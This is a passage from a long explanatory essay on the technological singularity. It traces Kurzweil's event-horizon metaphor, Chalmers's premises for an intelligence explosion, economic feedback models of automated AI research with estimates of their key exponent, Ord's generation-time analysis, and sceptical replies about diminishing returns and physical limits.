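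*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) makes the difference between the two views clearer. It discusses whether the Singularity is a "wall" or a "surge". More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to overcome the limits of human biology, defined the wall as a prediction horizon, a time past which people can say nothing useful about the future. He pointed out that this horizon need not stay at a fixed date, because even if faster progress reduced how many years ahead people can see, the horizon would still move forward as time passed. A surge is a rapid but continuous change from human life to something beyond it. More expected a surge, and thought that people as they are now would still find the result largely or completely incomprehensible.

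Kurzweil also chose the surge over the wall, but he drew a more hopeful conclusion. He thought a wall would require an infinite rate of change, which exponential growth never reaches. He also expected people to extend their own minds during this growth. He wrote that the changes at any point in time would be "comprehensible to someone", though that someone might be a superintelligence.

A few months later, in the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, the two men largely agreed. Vinge credited Moravec with observing that anyone who rides the curve of rising intelligence sees no singularity. He said the transition "could be pretty unknowable" to someone with only human intellect, who is left with only analogies. Kurzweil said that people cannot, by definition, describe processes more intelligent than themselves, but they can compare animals with humans and extend the comparison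 to humans and their intellectual descendants.

Kurzweil said that technology would appear to tear the fabric of human understanding by about the mid-2040s, but that people who merged with it would be able to keep up. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked why this would take until the 2040s if superintelligent AI came in 2029. Kurzweil answered that one machine passing the Turing test would not be enough, and that many more would have to follow, develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology. The answer convinced Yudkowsky that Kurzweil was using Vinge's word for "the ordinary progress of technology" (*How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, 2002).

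### The event horizon, 2005 and 2006

In the first chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil returned to the argument of his 2001 essay and made it a little more modest. In 2001 he disagreed with people who thought it impossible to look past the event horizon and make sense of what lies there. In 2005 he describes their view as being that people cannot make "complete sense" of it, and he accepts this as one reason for the name "Singularity". He writes that he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, even after several decades of thinking about it, but he still maintains that people can say meaningful things about life afterwards.

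The *Epilogue* (2005) to the book explains the comparison with a black hole. An observer outside the event horizon cannot easily see what lies inside. But pairs of particles form near the horizon, and sometimes one falls in while the other escapes. The escaping particles make up a faint glow called Hawking radiation. Kurzweil wrote that, according to current thinking, this glow carries coded information about the inside. Physicists have also worked out a good deal about black holes by reasoning, though nobody has been inside one. In the same way, he argued, people today can have "meaningful insights" into the Singularity.

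Kurzweil made his clearest statement the next year, after Kevin Kelly had criticised the book's charts. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) said that his metaphor referred to the event horizon, not to a point of infinity. He called seeing past this horizon "difficult rather than impossible" because Hawking radiation may let information out. He granted that it is impossible in classical physics, which leaves out quantum effects, but said that even then people could use their intelligence to infer what is inside.

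In his earlier exchange with More, Kurzweil had used the event horizon to represent the impenetrable wall he was arguing against, and had wrongly described it as infinitely dense. By 2006 he was pointing out that density at the horizon is finite, and was using the image for his own view that foresight is difficult but possible. The image also suited his claim about the observer, since he had said in 2002 that a black hole's horizon looks different from inside.

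Kurzweil used simpler words with general audiences. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on management writer Tom Peters's website about the 2005 book, he called the Singularity an event horizon "that's hard to see beyond". In *Ray Kurzweil*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode from between that book and its sequel, he said that people would multiply their intelligence many millions of times by 2045, and that it was "very hard to imagine what that will be like".

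### The 2024 book

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil returns to the metaphor of the centre of a black hole. He says it conveys "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with the intelligence people have now. This sounds stronger than his description a few lines earlier, where he calls the expansion of human intelligence difficult to comprehend. But in the sentence after the quoted one, he says that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens.

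Kurzweil comes closest to the popular summary near the end of the introduction, where he writes, "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity." He adds that people can still understand the transitions that lead up to it, and so help to make it safe. He rules out only confident predictions, which leaves room for more tentative ones. In his 2001 essay, he put more emphasis on how much people could already understand.

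### His argument, premise by premise

Kurzweil never sets out his case about foresight in one place. The following reconstruction puts together what he wrote between 2001 and 2024:

1. By the 2040s technology will change so fast that people with unenhanced brains cannot think quickly enough to keep up.
2. The minds that produce these changes will be far more intelligent than unenhanced people, who can describe such minds only by analogy.
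3. It is therefore difficult for people with today's brains to see past the Singularity.
4. Even so, people can build mental models of things they have never observed and draw conclusions from them, so they can already make some meaningful statements about life afterwards.
5. As the change happens, people will use the new technology to extend their own minds.
6. Those who do so will therefore understand changes that nobody could follow today.

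He illustrates the first premise with a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium for them, and they would use some of it to make themselves even more intelligent. Once they thought a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. That figure is based only on their speed, since a million hours is about 114 years, and their greater intelligence would add further progress.

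Some critics reply that progress would have to slow down when it became too fast for the people who make it. Kurzweil answers in the 2005 book that machines will be doing the work by then. He expects that unaided people will no longer be able to follow the cycle in which machines improve themselves, but that the cycle won't depend on them.

The *Epilogue* gives figures for the gap in intelligence. A human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second, and Kurzweil expects the civilisation of 2099 to perform 10^60, at least 10^41 times as many as one brain. He asks how people could imagine what such a civilisation will think and do.

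The fourth premise is his answer to that question. In the prologue to the 2005 book, Kurzweil connects it with the study of the brain. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had wondered whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as giraffes' brains clearly are. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already modelled parts of the brain, which he took as a sign that human intelligence is just above the level needed to understand and extend itself.

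The fifth premise depends on the merger that Kurzweil expects in the 2030s. Without it, people would have only the view from outside, about which he and Vinge largely agree. Even if the merger happens, it would help people understand events when they come but would not help anyone predict them now, so Kurzweil's claim to present foresight rests on the fourth premise alone.

### What Kurzweil predicts about life afterwards

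Kurzweil makes many predictions about the world past the horizon. Most of those below come from the first chapter of the 2005 book, and several also appear in the 2001 essay:

- By the end of this century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.
- People will be able to live as long as they want, and tiny robots will reverse ageing and clean up industrial pollution.
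- Most human experience will move into virtual reality, where people can take on other bodies and personalities, and a romantic partner can choose a different body for you from the one you choose for yourself.
- Swarms of robots called foglets will give physical surroundings some of the same flexibility.
- A million machines will be able to join into one mind and separate again, or do both at once.
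- Intelligence will make nearly optimal use of the nearby matter and energy for computing, and then spread through the universe as fast as physics allows.

Kurzweil thinks the most important thing people can know about the future is that it will still belong to human civilisation. He expects the new intelligence to grow out of human brains and human designs, so he considers the machines human even if they are not biological. This lets him assume that the new minds will keep some human purposes, which supports his more detailed predictions. When the host of the 2002 discussion asked why superior minds would serve unenhanced people, Kurzweil said they would honour their forebears and want to preserve knowledge of the past, much as people today value things from the past.

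Kurzweil is less definite about whether the outcome will be good. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would also increase people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, so "its full story has not yet been written". In 2024 he expected life on earth to be profoundly better by 2045 if people meet the challenges of the new technology, but said their survival is in question if they fail.

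### Where the popular summary goes beyond his words

The announcement for Bruce Sterling's talk *The Singularity* (2004) describes the already common assumption that accelerating technology will soon make the world unimaginable, so long-term thinking must be "either impossible or irrelevant". The announcement credits the concept of the Singularity to Vinge, who did say that long-term thinking would become impractical.

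People who attribute this attitude to Kurzweil turn "difficult" into "impossible". They also omit his usual condition that he is describing the view of people with today's minds, and his claim that enhanced people will be able to follow events. Readers could easily pick up the stronger view from his 2005 book, because he quotes other people expressing it. One section opens with a quotation from the writer Michael Anissimov, who expects a discontinuity "the likes of which I can't even begin to predict". Another opens with Vinge's warning that people will have to throw away all the previous rules. Kurzweil's own chapter then describes life after the Singularity in detail, including a conversation with a character from 2048.

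## The case that AI improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion

Vinge and Kurzweil both expected machines to improve themselves quickly once they matched people. This idea goes back to Good, who argued in 1965 that machines smarter than people could design still smarter ones. His argument does not depend on Kurzweil's curves. Later writers have made it more precise, and some have calculated how strong the feedback must be to cause an explosion.

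### Three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, broke Good's reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose which premise to deny. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ as one more intelligent than any person. AI++ is his term for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

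1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a reader can reject all of Kurzweil's dates and still accept the argument. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He gave little weight to hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

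A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Wars, resource shortages, a ban or a lack of interest could all do this. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people learn to simulate it closely, the result is AI. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role. Commentators Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that evolution may have needed extraordinary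 luck, since intelligent beings could only find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if engineers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The history of language models since 2010 supports his view. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe OpenAI's GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. Yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense.

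The third premise comes from Good. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some margin, and every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least that margin, then enough generations lead to AI++. For example, if each system is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than 100-fold in 49 generations.

### The proportionality thesis

The steps stay large only if better machines are also better at designing machines. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, the sequence can stall. In his example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains would compound to only about 21 percent, however many generations followed.

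Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis comes from differences among people. On his scale, Alan Turing had only modestly more design ability than an average person, but Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example suggests that within the human range, a little more ability can produce much better designs. It is weaker evidence about machines far above that range, because nobody has observed a designer that capable.

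However, the argument needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, as long as that type can keep improving for enough generations to reach AI++. Speed could also make up for some missing intelligence. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if its methods of thinking were no better than theirs, he thinks it would be many levels beyond people.

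The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series because they set a minimum size for each step. That is correct, but it leaves open whether every system can take a step of that size. Chalmers agrees that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on this question, and was a little disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

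A teacher in an audience at Berkeley adapted Good's argument to education. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity, including training teachers. It would therefore train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people would accept this conclusion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain may limit what any teacher can achieve. Defenders of Good therefore need a reason to think that designing AI is different. One reason is that AI designers can change the machine itself, whereas teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have.

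The thesis is an open question in recent work on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improvement methods, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that making an agent more capable does not necessarily make it better at producing further improvements.

Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single quantity, which some critics doubt. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can build a proportionately better programming system. That ability must also be linked to others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, the linked abilities will explode along with the first. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness.

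### A model of the feedback

Economists who study AI research have replaced the general question about proportionality with a narrower one that they can try to measure. Eth and Davidson introduce it with a simplified example. An AI system does research on its own software while its hardware stays fixed. It writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies, which together write two papers a month.

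Further improvements are harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 6, then 18. One copy writes the first 2 papers in 2 months, two copies write the next 6 in 3 months, and four copies write the next 18 in 4.5 months, so progress slows down. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 3, then 4.5. The same numbers of copies need 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and if this pattern continues, all the later doublings fit within eight months of the start. Research becomes harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers per doubling grows more slowly than the number of copies, which doubles each time.

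The general model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as

A′ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In work on AI the symbols have these meanings:

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, which determines how much research a given computer can do, and A′ is the rate at which A rises.
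- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how well researchers work side by side. It is at most 1, in which case twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and is greater than 0.

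If a fixed number of people do the research, A grows more slowly than an exponential, because its exponent, 1 − β, is below 1. Automation changes this by making the number of researchers depend on the software. With a total computing power of C, the amount of AI labour is

L = C·A

Putting this into the first equation gives

A′ = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, growth depends on the exponent p = 1 + λ − β, which plays the same role as φ in Sandberg's equation. Growth is exponential when p = 1, slower than exponential when p is below 1, and reaches infinity at a definite date when p is above 1.

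Authors use the letter r for two different quantities in this model. Ord uses it for the exponent, here called p. Eth and Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles, which in this model is the ratio λ/β. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one can be used to tell whether growth speeds up. But they are not interchangeable as measures of how fast it speeds up. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, p is 1.3 and the ratio r is 1.6, but with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, p is still 1.3 while r is 2.5.

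To see what the exponent does, suppose that the first doubling of A takes one year. The second doubling has to add twice as much, but A is now improving 2^p times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the first. The same factor applies to each later doubling. For p = 1.3 the factor is 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so each doubling takes about 19 percent less time than the last. All the doubling times together add up to

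1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 1/(1 − 0.812) ≈ 5.3 years

and A has no finite value after that. For p = 0.6 the factor is 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before.

| Doubling | p = 0.6 | p = 1 | p = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 1.3 years | 1 year | 0.81 years |
| 3rd | 1.7 years | 1 year | 0.66 years |
| 5th | 3.0 years | 1 year | 0.44 years |
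| 10th | 12 years | 1 year | 0.15 years |
| All ten | 47 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |

Ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, take ten times as long with p = 0.6 as with p = 1.3, although both cases start at the same speed.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson consider a first doubling of one month, which they regard as plausible because the first fully automated researchers would soon do far more work than people do now. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. With r = 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the software would improve without limit in less than three months if nothing stopped it.

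The model covers less than Good's argument because A measures how much work a computer can get through, so the feedback produces more researchers but not necessarily smarter ones. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI system could also put some of its research into becoming more intelligent. But this doesn't establish whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis is true.

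### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before anyone has automated AI research, because the same ratio governs research by people. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of the software, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If software grows at a steady rate, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. So λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of software, and

r = λ/β = (growth rate of software) / (growth rate of research labour)

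In computing generally, for example, the median family of algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Eth and Davidson calculate r = 4 from these rates, but recommend taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

Most of their other estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, whose analysts used the number of researchers in a field to stand for the work done in it:

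| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by how little training data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, so the data are consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion. Eth and Davidson also warn that this estimate measures the efficiency of training a system, while their simplified example depends on the efficiency of running one.

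They then adjust the figures. Better training methods multiply the gains from other techniques, such as tools that let a model work in several steps, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. But past software gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have needed the extra power for their experiments. They therefore lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stays fixed. Each adjustment is a matter of judgement and is large enough to move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

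*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a similar conclusion from estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates assign considerable probability to values above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1, and the available measures of research effort and progress are poor. The evidence makes an explosion from software alone plausible, but not clearly the most likely outcome.

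An intelligence explosion may not have to come from software alone. Davidson had earlier estimated r for computer chips at about 7 over the long run, and at about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though these figures may be somewhat too high. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of research in one model. In the model, progress in one field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop does. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of other research produced a singularity within six years. This result held even when some tasks slowed the rest of the research, as long as the automation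 of tasks advanced fast enough.

All these models assume that λ stays the same no matter how many researchers there are. The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He imagines a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to test one change before they can design the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but someone has to invent those tools first.

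The outcome therefore also depends on how fast this ability to divide up research grows. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than their number but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. In Trammell's model, a historical r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He nevertheless expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. To test how much parallel work helps, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop being useful.

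### Double exponential or infinite?

Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec disagreed about the size of the exponent long before anyone estimated r. In his 2001 equations, Kurzweil assumed that computing power V was proportional to knowledge W, so growth was double exponential only if spending also rose. Moravec suspected that the feedback could be much stronger.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) starts by assuming that independent inventions multiply one another's benefits, so computing power V rises exponentially with knowledge W (V = e^W). If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computing power grows exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research and add to knowledge in proportion to their power, then W′ = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where t counts up from negative values and computing power becomes infinite at t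 = 0.

Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, since new ideas often make older ones obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how far he could weaken them and still get a singularity. There was still one when V = W², though not when V = W. The V = W² case is plausible because it arises if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

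Kurzweil preferred an equation between these two. Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil suggested

A′ = k·A·log A

where k is a constant. Ord gives an example of how this could come about. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and let each researcher's contribution rise with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Then A grows double exponentially and never becomes infinite. Kurzweil, who had already fitted such a curve to the history of computing, found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

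Moravec's later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), shows how little separates the two positions. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that growth starting from 1 becomes infinite at time n. The singularity comes at t = 1 for an exponent of 2, at t = 10 for 1.1, and at t = 100 for 1.01, and it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. He also solved an equation almost the same as Kurzweil's, A′ = A·(1 + log A), and confirmed that it gives double exponential growth without a singularity, but he found that squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity again.

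Kurzweil is surely right that knowledge cannot become infinite, but this does not show that his equation describes the years before the limit better than Moravec's does. Some quantities can also become infinite without absurdity. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite if the machine stops making them. Measured as reliability, the same improvement is finite, since the machine has reached 100 percent.

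It would be hard to settle the matter with data. Under A′ = A^1.3, A reaches infinity in finite time, but under A′ = A·log A it does not. The growth rate of A is A^0.3 in the first case and log A in the second. At A = 100 these rates are 4.0 and 4.6, and at A = 1,000 they are 7.9 and 6.9. From A = 10 to A = 1,000 the first rate stays within 20 percent of the second, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in any of the estimates of r. They separate clearly only much later, and at A = 1,000,000 they are 63 and 14. Ord proves more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation.

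### Generation time

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. Real AI development happens in steps, because people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help design its successor. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

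If every round takes at least three months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the improvements are. For instance, if each round adds A² to A, the growth is double exponential, whereas the continuous equation A′ = A² gives a singularity.

Ord's theorem states exactly when a singularity is possible. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive rounds. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

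- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time
- A grows beyond every limit as the rounds continue

He names the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. It requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet it because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink toward zero, but together they take forever.

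Neither condition can make up for the failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. The gains keep shrinking, yet A becomes infinite at a finite date because the rounds shorten just fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

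The best-known example of shrinking generations is by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the research. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

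2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of it the computers are infinitely fast. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a machine can think faster without thinking better. He observes that the two would work well together. If each generation were also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

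Each round might have a minimum length of three months, however fast the researchers think, because they have to wait for a factory to make the new chips. In that case, the first four rounds still take 3.75 years in total, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, and every later round also takes three months. The table gives the computers' speed as a multiple of their starting speed.

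| Years | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | no finite value | 512 |
| 10 | no finite value | 537 million |

With the floor, growth becomes an ordinary exponential, with speed doubling every three months. For the first 3.75 years, nobody could tell from the speeds alone which case they were in.

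It is hard to judge how short rounds of AI research can become, because parts of the process take very different amounts of time. Ord notes that an agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, while designing a better way to train a large model takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower ones make no progress. Eth and Davidson respond to worries about training time by arguing that more efficient methods can shorten training as well as improve its results. For instance, a thirtyfold gain in efficiency could allow a run a third as long and leave a tenfold gain for making the system larger. They suggest that training time could approach zero if each run is somewhat shorter than the last. By Ord's theorem, this would not be enough for a singularity,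 as the example of rounds lasting 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year shows. Eth and Davidson also do not claim that runs could keep getting shorter forever.

Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a singularity is the normal case, though it looked like a rare exception in the continuous models. In his sketch of how such an explosion might go, AI first improves at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over their work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth continues as a much faster exponential, and later levels off as the systems approach some limit on their ability.

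An intelligence explosion in Good's sense doesn't require this sequence to reach infinity. Even if the doubling time stops shrinking at three months, Solomonoff's computers still become 16 times faster every year. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, because if automation made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, AI would advance as much each year as it would in a decade of human research.

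## The case that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns

In Jones's model, AI research speeds up only if the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Estimates from past research disagree about which grows faster, and sceptics expect it to be the difficulty. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues this in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* and concludes that the hypothesis is improbable.

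Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that the singularity hypothesis then requires. In the version he attacks, the intelligence of self-improving machines rises at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average person's by several orders of magnitude. Even exponential growth can be too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

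### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls the claim that such growth will happen extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Its defenders therefore need strong evidence that the growth will happen, not just that it is physically possible. They also have to show that it would last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

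A reader who commented on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, disagrees about what counts as extraordinary. Some studies of economic history, such as one by David Roodman in 2020, suggest that the world economy's growth rate has risen over the long run, and the reader sees nothing extraordinary in forecasting that this pattern will roughly continue. That is a fair point about economic growth, though the reader admits that it doesn't imply a singularity in intelligence. The failed population curve of 1960 is also a reason for caution about projecting such growth patterns into the future.

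The more growth the claim involves, the more evidence it needs. Another reader argued in the same discussion that a few days of explosive growth would be enough if it ended with people no longer the most intelligent beings. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing an event horizon. Thorstad's demand is reasonable for growth by many factors of ten. It has less force against someone who expects only that AI will match human researchers and that its software will then become thirty times as efficient within a year, as in the slower of Eth and Davidson's two examples.

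### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without throwing anything back. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly.

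His main example is Moore's law. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that the law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and capital. By 2014, each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

Human researchers spend ever longer learning what others have already discovered, which is one cause of this decline. AI systems doing research could avoid it because they can hold an enormous stock of knowledge. But Thorstad argues that the main cause lies in the problem itself, so machines will run out of easy discoveries too. Even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

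The reader who defended long-run growth replies that progress can still speed up if AI research grows faster than its difficulty, as Jones's model already allows.

The figures for Moore's law illustrate this reply. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, a rise of about three millionfold. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count, so r was about 5, in line with Davidson's estimates for chips. If every doubling of chip power had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the decline in productivity. That didn't happen because the researchers were people, and because better chips also depended on factories. The eighteenfold rise is therefore evidence that research gets harder,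 but it doesn't show that AI labour would fail to keep up.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam has proposed a much steeper rise in difficulty, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If so, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), or 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. Naam later returned to the sceptical side with *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

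This leaves out that the team, with an ability of 1, has just built a machine with an ability of 2. If the same rule applies to that machine, it can build one with an ability of 2.8, which can build one of 3.4, and the series approaches 4. Each successor is better than the last, but the gains shrink toward zero. Naam's general point therefore still holds, but only if a single machine designs each successor in a fixed time. The owners of the second machine could run many copies of it, which would add researchers as well as ability.

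### Physical limits

Chips also show how a long trend can run into physical limits. Thorstad notes that packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy, and that a circuit overheats if too much energy flows through it. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects interfere with them. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles, and growth to slow at least while engineers look for ways around them.

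Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, adds in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that limits can emerge from a system's complexity. For instance, people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, a number that researchers have linked to brain size. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that the maximum is far above it.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to Walsh that the physical limits may be so far away that they would make no difference to an intelligence explosion. Limits on chips also matter less if the explosion comes from better software running on the same hardware. Growth must end eventually, but neither Yampolskiy nor Walsh can say where the limits are, so we don't know whether machines will far surpass people before reaching them.

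### Exponential hardware and linear gains

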